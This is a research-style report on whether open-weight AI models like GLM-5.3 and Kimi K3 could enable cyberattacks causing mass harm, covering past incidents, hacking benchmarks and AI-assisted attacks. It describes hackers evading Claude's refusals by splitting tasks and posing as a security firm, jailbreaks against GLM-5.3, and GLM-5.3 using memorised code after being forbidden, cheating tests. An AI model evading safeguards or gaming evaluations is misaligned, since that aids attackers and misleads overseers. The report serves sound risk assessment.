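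The attacks on Change Healthcare and CDK Global caused widespread disruption without a worm. Thousands of other organizations relied on each company, so disabling its network stopped work at all of them. The attack on Jaguar Land Rover disrupted its suppliers, because it was the main customer of many small firms. The Cyber Monitoring Centre counted more than 5,000 affected British organizations, although the attackers had broken into only Jaguar Land Rover.

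An accident shows how much damage a single shared product can do. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The insurance analysts Parametrix estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion, including about $1.9 billion in health care. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 80 minutes, but many machines could not start up to receive the correction, so technicians had to repair them one at a time. An attacker who controlled such an update channel could do at least as much damage, and would not withdraw the update or help with the repairs. Gaining that control is the hard part, though the NotPetya attackers managed it with a small Ukrainian software firm.

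Slow recovery can make the losses from a cyberattack much larger. NotPetya looked like ransomware, but Withers notes that it gave victims no way to recover their files. Maersk, one of the victims, had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs. Change Healthcare paid a $22 million ransom and still needed months to restore all its services.

Most attacks have none of these features. Some only steal data, which leaves the victim able to work. Others hit one organization that can restore its systems from backups or continue by other means. In November 2026, a cyberattack led Britain's Department for Work and Pensions to take online services down, but regular benefit and pension payments continued as normal, according to the department's *Temporary disruption to some DWP online services* (2026).

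Only some of the costly attacks depended on exploiting software. The intruders at Colonial Pipeline and Change Healthcare used stolen credentials. One security consultant told Stevenson that successful attacks still usually begin with "a stolen login or a convincing request to move money". A model excellent at writing exploits would therefore have helped little with the first step of some of these attacks, though it might have helped the intruders once they were inside.

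### Why attackers rarely damage power and water systems

In December 2015 hackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity companies. They had spent more than six months in the companies' networks, stealing passwords and learning how operators controlled the grid. Then they took over the operators' screens and opened circuit breakers at dozens of substations. They also disabled equipment the companies would need for remote repairs. Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within about six hours. For the loss to reach $500 million, customers would have had to lose an average of more than $2,200 each.

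A year later the same group attacked a transmission station near Kyiv and cut off about a fifth of the city's power for roughly an hour. The security company Dragos later concluded that the attackers had also tried to disable devices that protect the equipment from dangerous currents, so that engineers might damage it when they switched the power back on. The attempt failed because the attackers had written the devices' network addresses in the wrong order.

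An attacker who wants to break machinery has to know how that particular plant works. Opening a valve may do nothing if another one is closed, and many plants have mechanical safety devices that no computer can override. The attackers had this knowledge in two cases that did cause physical harm. Stuxnet, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant, and its developers knew the plant's equipment in detail. In 2000 an Australian who had worked for the firm that installed a council's sewage control system used that system to release some 800,000 liters of raw sewage into parks and rivers.

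An intruder needs time to learn how a plant works and must avoid discovery while doing so. Withers argues that this helps explain why cyberattacks played only a modest part in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, since sophisticated operations take months of planning and thousands of hours of labor. He expects that sufficiently capable AI could remove this constraint. AI could plausibly read manuals and map a network much faster than a human team, but it could not stop a repair crew from driving to a substation to restore power.

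The American water attacks of 2026 show how much disruption an attacker can cause with access alone. The hackers reached industrial controllers, the small computers that run pumps and valves, because utilities had left them connected to the internet. They locked operators out by changing passwords and network addresses. More than 30 systems in Minnesota lost controllers (Stanciuc, 2026, *CISA warns hackers are increasingly targeting US water systems after Minnesota attack*). Some utilities told residents to boil their water and switched to manual operation (Lyngaas, 2026, *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge*). In Alpena Township, Michigan, staff lost remote monitoring, but water and sewer service continued (DysruptionHub, *Alpena Township, Michigan, restores water and sewer monitoring after cyberattack*).

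Manual operation works only if a utility still has enough staff who know how to do it, and it becomes harder to sustain as the outage goes on. Some physical damage also takes little knowledge to cause. In October 2026 an attack shut down refrigerators at 150 to 200 Intermarché supermarkets in France and almost 100 belonging to another chain, and prosecutors said it had also caused fires, according to Digital Journal's *French supermarket chains say cyberattack forced refrigerator shutdown* (2026). Food spoils once the cooling stops, so an attacker only has to switch the refrigerators off. Hospitals have the same weakness, because patients can suffer when staff lose access to records and test results.

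### Deaths

Most evidence that cyberattacks kill people comes from hospitals. The economists Hannah Neprash, Claire McGlave and Sayeh Nikpay studied ransomware attacks on American hospitals between 2016 and 2021, using records from Medicare, the public insurance program mainly for older people. Among patients already in the hospital when an attack began, deaths rose from about 3 in 100 to about 4 in 100. They estimated that the attacks killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients. The total is probably higher, since they did not count patients with other insurance.

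Attributing a single death to a cyberattack is much harder. When ransomware closed the emergency department of Düsseldorf's university hospital in 2020, an ambulance took a 78-year-old woman to another city and she died. German prosecutors concluded that the delay had not been decisive. In London, a patient died in 2024 after criminals attacked Synnovis, the company that ran a hospital trust's blood tests. The trust confirmed in 2025 that a long wait for a test result had contributed to the death, along with other factors.

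Disruption also doesn't always show up as deaths. WannaCry led English hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments, but a 2019 study by Ghafur and colleagues compared hospital records from that week with other weeks and found no rise in mortality. Total deaths are a crude measure, though, and would not include the harm to a patient whose cancer was diagnosed too late.

The American estimate of 42 to 67 deaths is close to SB 53's threshold of more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, but only because it adds up many attacks by unrelated gangs over six years. The pager attack that killed and wounded people across Lebanon in September 2024 depended on explosives that Israel had hidden inside the pagers, though it is sometimes called a cyberattack. An attack that disabled many hospitals during a heat wave or an epidemic might kill dozens of people, but there is no clear precedent for one.

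### How often criminals reach the dollar threshold

Ordinary criminals can cause $500 million of damage without meaning to. The gang that attacked Change Healthcare received $22 million, less than 1% of what the attack cost UnitedHealth. The gang only needed a victim that could pay, and the damage was so large because of Change Healthcare's role in American health care. Still, this is the only case in the table where criminals clearly crossed the bar on critical infrastructure, and states carried out the other two.

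Such attacks are also much rarer than ordinary ransomware attacks. Criminals named 7,561 victims on their websites in the first nine months of 2026, about 40% more than a year earlier, according to insurance data that Stevenson cites. Withers reports estimates that cybercrime costs the world hundreds of billions of dollars a year. At $200 billion a year, losses would reach $500 million in less than a day, nearly all from attacks too small to meet the threshold. A model could therefore make cybercrime much worse without causing a critical harm as SB 1047 defined it.

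Three attacks crossed the bar in the nine years from 2017 to 2025, an average of one every three years. With so few cases, a change in the rate would be hard to detect. If such attacks occurred independently at that average rate, any three-year period would have about a 26% chance of containing two or more. Two such attacks by the end of 2028 would therefore be weak evidence that AI had made them more common. WannaCry and NotPetya came within seven weeks of each other and used the same leaked exploit, and such clustering makes a change in the rate even harder to detect. To judge AI's contribution, investigators will have to establish what a model did in particular attacks.

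## How well do open-weight models find and exploit vulnerabilities?

GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August 2026, turns known software flaws into working exploits almost as often as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release in April largely because of this skill. The best open-weight models can also sometimes take over a small simulated company network without human help. By most estimates, they are four to seven months behind the best closed models. There is less evidence that they can find new flaws, and much of it is a developer's count of its own model's discoveries.

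### What the three main tests measure

CyberGym is a collection of 1,507 flaws that people have already found and fixed in 188 software projects. The model receives the old code and a short description of the flaw, and must produce an input that triggers it in the old version but not in the repaired one. For the water utilities' login page, the model would be told that some visitors can get in without a password and would have to work out how. A high score shows that a model is good at reproducing known flaws, but not that it would have noticed them unaided. Triggering a flaw also often only crashes the program, which gives an attacker no control over it.

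ExploitBench, from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, tests the next stage, turning a flaw into an attack. It covers 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) describes the procedure in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The model receives a flawed copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and builds the most powerful exploit it can. A scoring program then runs the exploit and checks which of 16 abilities it gives an attacker.

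A model earns the lowest marks for reaching the faulty code and crashing V8. It earns more for reading and writing memory that should be off limits, and more still for controlling which instruction the program runs next. The top mark is for arbitrary code execution, which means making the program run any code the attacker chooses. Testers usually report the share of all available marks that a model earned, so a model can score 30% without achieving arbitrary code execution.

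ExploitBench shows the model the patch, so its task resembles exploiting an N-day during the patch gap. It doesn't measure the ability to find zero-days.

"The Last Ones" is a simulated company network that the UK's AISI uses to test whole attacks. It has about 20 computers in four sections, and the attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, much like the Change Healthcare intruders once they had logged in with stolen credentials, and must plan and carry out the rest of the attack by itself. Testers usually give it ten attempts, each with a limit of 100 million tokens, and count the steps it completes.

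### Open models before GLM-5.3

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since 2019. Before the release, OpenAI tried to estimate how dangerous the model could become if misused. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how its researchers trained a copy to be as good at hacking as possible by having it practice on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a prepared system to find a hidden string of text. Even this copy did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already rated below "High" for cyber risk. OpenAI requires stronger safeguards for models that reach "High".

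OpenAI had an interest in this result because it supported the company's decision to publish the weights. But its method was more demanding than most later tests. AISI and CAISI tested the more capable open models of 2026 without first training them to hack, so those scores are closer to a lower bound on the models' hacking ability than to a worst-case estimate.

AISI released its first public comparison of open and closed models in July 2026. It tested them on a simulated network called "The Last Ones" and on 70 shorter tasks, which ranged from problems for a technical person with little security knowledge to ones for someone with more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released in June, performed about as well on the short tasks, at all four levels of difficulty, as the best closed models of February, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. On the simulated network it got about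 as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025.

AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The institute has no model to sell, so this is one of the more disinterested estimates. It considers the seven-month figure weaker because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

The results for the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro show why both kinds of test are useful. On the short tasks, it matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On the simulated network, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models for hacking even when it was new. V4-Pro could solve many separate problems but was worse at combining the steps. AISI could not tell whether models stall on the network because they lack a particular hacking skill or because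 they lose track of a long task.

The open models were also cheaper. AISI compared costs on the tasks that both models in a pair solved every time:

| | Cost per task | Cost of one 100-million-token attempt on a network |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (closed) | $15.17 | about $85 |
| GLM-5.2 (open) | $6.12 | about $46 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (closed) | $12.50 | about $85 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (open) | $0.28 | $1.19 |

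At these prices, one attempt with Opus 4.5 costs as much as 71 attempts with V4-Pro. But extra attempts help only if the model sometimes gets past the hard steps, and V4-Pro usually stopped before that point. The comparison also uses the developers' advertised prices, and costs would be different for someone who runs the weights on their own machines or on machines they have broken into.

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 separately and reached nearly the same conclusion, that its hacking ability is close to that of Opus 4.6. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, against 38.1% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview. On a set of 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges, it solved 39%, while Mythos Preview solved 66% and GPT-5.5 solved 70%. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) had been more favorable, describing GLM-5.2 as rivaling Opus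 4.8 and GPT-5.5 as an agent, meaning a model that carries out long tasks with software tools.

AISI's findings agree with CAISI's, which makes it less likely that CAISI played down GLM-5.2. A reader might suspect it of doing so because it is a US government body assessing the Chinese competitors of American companies.

CAISI's method makes closed models look further ahead than they are for an ordinary attacker. CAISI switched off the American models' filters to measure their full ability, but the public versions have those filters on. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious requests, but none of the ten exploit-writing tasks on which CAISI checked for refusals. The safety nonprofit SaferAI also found no refusals when it gave GLM-5.2 offensive hacking tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. A criminal without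 special access may therefore have got more help from GLM-5.2 than from a stronger closed model.

### Kimi K3's single complete attack

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and the US institute CAISI tested the model together and published their results on 23 July. In their tests, Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24% (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

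Kimi K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws, while the most capable models achieved it on about 20. It scored only for earlier, necessary stages of an attack, such as crashing V8 or gaining some access to its memory. A skilled person might be able to complete the attack from there, but an unskilled one would have been left with an exploit that did not work.

Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in "The Last Ones", compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. Four publicly released closed models had already done so, and the two most reliable succeeded in six and seven out of ten attempts.

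Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. If the attempts were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. But one success is enough to show that the model can do it. The two institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own if someone directs it and gives it initial access. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

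The joint assessment was preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted Kimi K3 limited which tests the institutes could run, so they based their rating of its overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone.

### GLM-5.3 catches up on exploit writing

Z.ai published its own scores for GLM-5.3 when it announced the model in August. The company had a strong interest in high scores. It had listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and by July its market value had grown from $7 billion to about $65 billion, according to CAISI.

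GLM-5.3's most publicized score was 84.5% on CyberGym, slightly above the 83.8% of Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). The difference is about 11 of the 1,507 flaws and could easily be due to chance. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 did less well than Western models on other security tests. The CyberGym result is therefore good evidence that Z.ai had reached the leading group at reproducing known flaws, but it gives little reason to think GLM-5.3 was better than Mythos 5 at hacking overall.

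Z.ai's ExploitBench score is more informative because others have checked it. Z.ai reported 54.4%, and Japan's AI Safety Institute, a government body, got 52.1% when it ran the same test in October. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes the institute's work in detail and gives the score from CAISI's September assessment, about 9.8 out of 16.

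| ExploitBench, share of available marks | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | Closed models in the same test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, July | 21.4% | | | Opus 4.8: 38.1%; GPT-5.5: 40.7%; Mythos Preview: 57.2% |
| UK AISI / CAISI, July | 24% | 32% | | |
| Z.ai, August | | | 54.4% | |
| CAISI, September | | | about 61% | |
| Japan's institute, October | 21.0% | | 52.1% | Opus 4.8: 32.6% |

CAISI's September figure is higher partly because CAISI counted the best of three attempts at each flaw, while the Japanese institute made only one. The other differences are small, given that the testers used different software and settings. A tester with no commercial interest came within about two points of Z.ai's figure, which is some reason to trust it, although developers' own claims often warrant skepticism.

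The Japanese institute also looked at how far each exploit got. GLM-5.3 reached the top tier on 8 of the 41 flaws, executing arbitrary code on seven and controlling the program's next instruction on the eighth. Opus 4.8 reached that tier once and GLM-5.2 never did. The institute seems to have reused Opus 4.8's score from an earlier report instead of retesting the model under the new settings, so the comparison may be a little unfair to Opus.

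GLM-5.3 took about 74 hours to work on all 41 flaws, at an estimated cost of $679. That is roughly $17 per flaw attempted, or about $97 per flaw on which it achieved full code execution.

The institute's first run greatly underestimated the hacking ability of Z.ai's new model, GLM-5.3. The model averaged 0.61 points out of 16, well below its predecessor's 2.80. The institute then found that the model had never called the scoring tool on 32 of the 41 flaws, so any exploits it wrote for them earned nothing. After the institute changed three settings that governed how the testing software handled the model's reasoning, the average rose to 8.34.

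#### The comparison with Mythos Preview

In Anthropic's own tests, published on 29 September, GLM-5.3 produced working exploits in 12% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 14%, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). GLM-5.3 succeeded 50 times and Mythos Preview 56 times in 410 attempts each on ExploitBench, with ten attempts per flaw. A gap of six successes is too small to show that either model is better.

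Anthropic has conflicting interests in this result. It sells closed models, so it benefits if people regard a free rival as dangerous. But it also benefits if people believe that nobody else can match its products, and this result undercuts that belief. CAISI's figures are consistent with Anthropic's, since CAISI's July score for Mythos Preview, 57.2%, is close to what Z.ai and the Japanese institute found for GLM-5.3.

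Success rates in Anthropic's test are much lower than in the joint British and American test, where the best models achieved full code execution on about half of the flaws. The two tests may have used different models, limits on effort or definitions of a working exploit, so comparing models within one test is safer than comparing them across the two.

In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) also report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. They conclude that the release significantly increased the capabilities available to malicious users, but add that defenders can benefit from the model too. The finding about safeguards matters most for people who use GLM-5.3 through a hosted service. Stronger refusals would have only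 briefly delayed a skilled attacker who had his own copy of the weights.

#### Longer attacks

GLM-5.3 did less well when it had to carry out a whole attack. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks and whose clients include OpenAI and Anthropic, gave it 13 simulated attacks modeled on real incidents. The model had to choose a route, complete steps that depended on one another and recover when something failed. It finished three of the attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, and did not refuse any of the 13.

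AsiaOne reports that OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate Irregular test, although the two sets of scenarios were not identical. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular first saw progress like GLM-5.3's in GPT-5.2, a closed model from December 2025.

This fits the pattern AISI found with GLM-5.2. Open models come closer to closed ones when they are given a defined problem, such as one flaw to exploit, than when they have to manage a long operation. An attacker who can plan the operation himself can make up for some of this by giving the model one problem at a time. A beginner relies more on the model to run the whole attack, so ExploitBench scores understate the gap for him.

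### Finding flaws that nobody knows about

None of the three main tests requires a model to discover a new flaw. CyberGym gives the model a description of the flaw, ExploitBench supplies the patch, and "The Last Ones" contains weaknesses its builders planted.

The most direct evidence on discovery comes from Z.ai, which worked with two Chinese universities and several security firms to run GLM-5.3 on real software. The company counted 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects and rated 1,097 as medium to high severity. According to SC Media, some were in operating systems and browser engines, and some were about 40 years old. For comparison, Fasano and colleagues report that the defenders with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

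Both totals depend on how many programs people searched, how much computing they paid for and what they counted as a vulnerability, so neither is a success rate. Z.ai's total also doesn't show how many of the flaws an attacker could use, how many false reports the security firms discarded, or how much of the work those firms did themselves. But if even a tenth of the 1,097 more serious flaws were usable, that would be over a hundred new ways to attack widely used software.

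In a more controlled test, Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. The model often succeeded, but a review showed that in about 80% of its successful runs it had drawn on code it remembered from training. A model that remembers the original code can find a planted flaw by looking for what has changed, but this doesn't help it find flaws that were already in the original.

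In some runs, memory only supported a finding the model had already made, and Irregular has seen closed models do the same. But in a separate test, Irregular forbade GLM-5.3 to reproduce code from memory, and the model repeatedly did so anyway to reach correct answers. Testers therefore can't remove the problem by telling the model not to use its memory or by cutting off its internet access.

ExploitBench may have a similar weakness. The vulnerabilities it tests are public, and the Japanese institute warned that a model could have seen analyses of them, or even finished exploits, during training. This matters less for an attacker who targets known vulnerabilities in unpatched systems, because an exploit the model remembers from training can work as well as one it develops itself.

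Models that search for new flaws also produce many false leads. *GLM-5.3*, a review of Z.ai's benchmarks, reports that CyberGym's researchers found 759 crashes that might have pointed to unknown flaws and, after checking them by hand, confirmed nine zero-days, or about one in 84. Those results came from the weaker models of 2025, and the rate has probably improved, but most published scores still omit the work of sorting real findings from false ones.

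That work is a smaller obstacle for attackers than for defenders, because a software maker has to look into every credible report, while an attacker needs only one exploitable flaw. A model that can write exploits also does part of the sorting, since a working exploit on a test machine proves that the flaw is real.

### How far behind are open models now?

Estimates of how far GLM-5.3 lags behind the leading models differ by a few months. CAISI called it the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far and put it about four months behind the leading American systems, according to AsiaOne. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the lag at six to seven months, using an index from the research organization Epoch AI that combines several tests.

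If open-weight models lag closed ones by four months, GLM-5.3 is about as capable as the best closed model of April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If the lag is six to seven months, the comparison is with January or February, when the best closed model was closer to Opus 4.6. Only the shorter lag would mean that the public can now download a model as capable as the one Anthropic held back. Results from Z.ai, Anthropic and the Japanese institute support the shorter lag for writing exploits, while Irregular's results support the longer one for long attacks.

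A lag in months is also a poor measure of how much more a closed model can do. When progress is slow, a model six months behind may be nearly as good. But Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever measured, and April's models were much more capable than February's.

Open models have kept improving since GLM-5.3. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), AISI finds that Moonshot's newer model, whose weights became public in November, matches Anthropic's Mythos 5, from June, on three new simulated networks with stronger security than the older ones. AISI judges that the gap between open and closed models has broadly held. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed AISI's hardest network, but OpenAI's closed GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra now have, according to Kovacs's *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its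 First Round* (2026).

### What the tests leave out

AISI's test network "The Last Ones" has no security staff or defensive software, so a model faces no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm in a real company. It can keep trying until something works, whereas on a real network the first few failures might lead someone to disconnect the machine. AISI's newer networks have stronger protection, but the detailed results for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 come from "The Last Ones".

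A real network may also have no route to the attacker's goal, while a simulated one always does, because its builders want to measure how far a model gets along it. The model starts inside the simulated network, whereas a real attacker must first steal a password or find another way in, and he may not manage that even with the model's help.

ExploitBench has similar limits. It runs V8 by itself, whereas the Chrome browser confines V8 in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the system. The Japanese institute recorded seven cases of full code execution, but an attacker who gains control of V8 in Chrome usually needs at least one more flaw to escape the sandbox and take over the computer. V8 is also a single program, and success against it doesn't guarantee success against the software in a hospital or a bank.

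The most important omission for critical infrastructure is industrial equipment, since none of the detailed scores above comes from a power station or a waterworks. An intruder at such a site has to learn how that particular plant works, as in the Ukrainian grid attacks. A model trained largely on public code may have had much less training data on an old pump controller than on Chrome, and it may have no copy of the controller to practice on. But some of this equipment is so badly protected that an intruder needs no new exploit.

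Low success rates offer little reassurance, because attackers can try many targets. Suppose a model completes one attack in ten, as Kimi K3 did on "The Last Ones", and each run costs $50. A gang that attacked 2,500 equally weak networks would break into about 250 of them for $125,000 in computing. If each successful attack did $2 million of damage, the total would be $500 million, SB 1047's threshold. However, the gang would first need access to all 2,500 networks, and it would have to avoid owners noticing the attacks or warning one another.

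The tests can also understate what a model can do. AISI did not tune its setup to get the most out of open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. CAISI left GLM-5.2's trained refusals in place. An attacker can remove the refusals, train the model on more examples, give it better tools and run it for longer than any tester would pay for. The Japanese institute raised GLM-5.3's score nearly fourteenfold by correcting three settings, without changing the weights.

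## Has AI hacking caused harm on that scale?

AI hacking has probably not caused harm on that scale. No AI-assisted attack on the public record has caused mass casualties or clearly done $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure. Attackers have used models to write malware, break into networks and move around inside them, mostly to spy, steal data or extort money. Thieves took $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026, but nobody has shown that an AI model did the hacking. Investigators do not appear to have publicly traced any damaging attack to GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3. However, GLM-5.3's weights have been public for only about 14 weeks, and investigators often cannot tell which model an attacker used.

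### What still has to happen after the exploit works

Suppose an intruder has a working exploit for the valve software that 300 water utilities use. Before he can do serious damage with it, he has to:

1. reach a machine that runs the software, which may take a stolen password or an employee who opens the wrong file;
2. spread from that machine to others by finding more accounts and permissions;
3. reach the controllers that run the pumps and valves, which a careful utility keeps on a separate network;
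4. cause the effect, which means knowing what a command will do at that particular plant;
5. outlast the response, because staff can disconnect machines, restore backups and turn valves by hand.

If an attacker had an even chance at each of five independent steps, he would succeed about 3% of the time. A model that made entry certain would raise that to about 6%, and one that also made spread certain would raise it to 12.5%. Better hacking tools would help him, but he could still fail at the remaining steps.

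Attackers can sometimes skip steps. WannaCry and NotPetya spread by themselves, and some American water utilities had left their controllers connected to the internet before the attacks of July 2026. Spies and thieves can also stop early, because they want data or money and don't need to damage equipment.

In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, gives an example of why an attack takes more than an exploit. The research organization Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from anyone who visited it in the Firefox browser. A criminal with the same exploit would still have to get the right people to visit the site.

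### Attacks with closed models

In February 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI reported that hackers linked to Russia, China, Iran and North Korea had used OpenAI's closed models for research, translation and simple coding. The companies had found no significant attack that used the models.

By September 2025, hackers were using a closed model to do most of the work in a real espionage operation. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how they used Claude against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic is highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the hackers. They chose the targets and built a framework around Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Claude then explored the networks, wrote exploits, collected passwords and sorted the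 stolen data by intelligence value. To get around Claude's refusals, the hackers split the work into harmless-looking tasks and told Claude that it worked for a security firm.

Anthropic estimates that AI did 80–90% of the work, while people made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each campaign. The hackers got into only a small number of the targets. Claude sometimes invented passwords, or presented public information as a secret it had stolen. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) adds that the victims included critical infrastructure, but the harm Anthropic describes is data theft, with no damage to equipment or services.

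Because the hackers used a hosted model, Anthropic could notice them, close their accounts over the next ten days and warn the victims.

Guru and colleagues also studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They compared what each user had asked Claude to do with MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalog of attackers' techniques:

| What the user had Claude help with | Share of the 832 accounts |
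|---|---|
| Evading defenses, by any method | 84.4% |
| Writing malware | 67.3% |
| Collecting data from a compromised computer | 55.9% |
| Gaining higher privileges, or causing the final effect | 22.5% |
| Moving from one machine to another inside a network | 6.5% |

Most of this is preparation. Techniques for causing the final effect, such as destroying data or stopping a service, made up only 2.8% of the 13,873 actions in the study. But use shifted toward later steps between the first and second halves of the year. Searches for accounts inside a network rose by 8.9%, while phishing, which attackers use to get in, fell by 8.6%.

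The share of accounts that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56%. This is weaker evidence of growing harm than it sounds, because the rating adds together the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. An account can therefore score well above zero without having harmed anyone. Guru and colleagues also accept that better detection may explain part of the rise.

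Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) gives some support to the fear that AI makes unskilled attackers more capable. The least skilled users worked with about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled with about 20, though the study doesn't show how well they carried them out.

### Attacks where the model is unknown

Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools* describes a ransomware attack on British schools in September 2026 that the security company Bitdefender investigated. The main evidence that the attacker used AI is the timing of the commands. When a command failed, the next attempt came 40 to 101 seconds later, whether the attacker had changed one word or rewritten the whole command. Moving on to a new task took minutes. Baciu interprets this to mean that a person chose each task and a model handled the retries.

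The model seems to have helped with the second step, spreading. The attacker linked the schools' separate account systems so that a login from one would work in another, which is fiddly, error-prone work. Apart from the program that encrypted the files, the attacker mainly used ordinary Windows tools and a few public hacking tools. The case is therefore poor evidence about exploit-writing, since a model good at system administration but bad at exploits could have done much the same.

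Bitdefender had no access to the attacker's machine, so it could not tell which model he used, whether it ran locally, or whether he was copying text between a chatbot and the school's network.

Google reported more advanced automation in November. Its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers moving from basic prompting to frameworks in which several AI agents work together. Both state-backed and criminal groups are adopting these frameworks, according to *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026). *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that one framework exploited already patched flaws in real attacks with no human input.

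That is the closest match so far between actual crime and ExploitBench, which also tests models on patched flaws. But Arghire and Markovic name no model and no loss in their summaries of the case, so it is not evidence that an open model was responsible. Google also has a commercial interest in the findings, since its *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) promotes its AI defense product alongside them.

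Other warnings are more general. In September Google warned that AI was giving attackers with fewer resources the reach of a state (Townsend, 2026, *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*). Uren reports that in June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was accelerating "the speed, scale, and sophistication of cyber threats".

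The cases show AI helping attackers break into systems, spread through them and steal data faster. None shows a model operating industrial equipment to cause damage, or keeping a victim from recovering. The attacks on Ukraine's power grid fell short at those steps.

### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.34 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. This was more than 12 times SB 1047's threshold. *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) summarizes the company's own account of the theft.

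In June a Binance engineer downloaded malicious software while trying to install a popular AI coding tool. Binance found the infection and replaced his computer, but the attackers had already learned who his colleagues were. In September another engineer received a fake job offer. After several interviews, including a video call with a supposed chief executive, he downloaded a coding test that contained malware (Constantin, 2026, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*). On 20 October the attackers used his computer and an internal Binance AI tool to take over the machines of two developers who worked on the exchange's wallets. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to make Binance's systems approve the transfers.

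An AI tool therefore played some part, but it belonged to the victim. The attackers appear to have exploited its access to the company's systems, though public accounts do not explain exactly how. Exploiting a tool's access is different from using a model to find flaws and write exploits, and keeping such a model's weights private would not have solved this problem.

The attackers may also have used AI of their own. Constantin (2026), in *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft*, reports that security experts suspect they did, because recent thefts have been so complex and precise, but that nobody has confirmed it. Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, found no evidence that AI agents directly carried out the attack, though he thinks its speed suggests that the hackers use AI to improve their methods. Speed is weak evidence of this,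 because an ordinary script can move money to a new wallet every 25 seconds, as the thieves did.

The FBI blames TraderTraitor, a North Korean state hacking group that it also blames for a $1.5 billion theft from the exchange Bybit in 2025. North Korea denies involvement.

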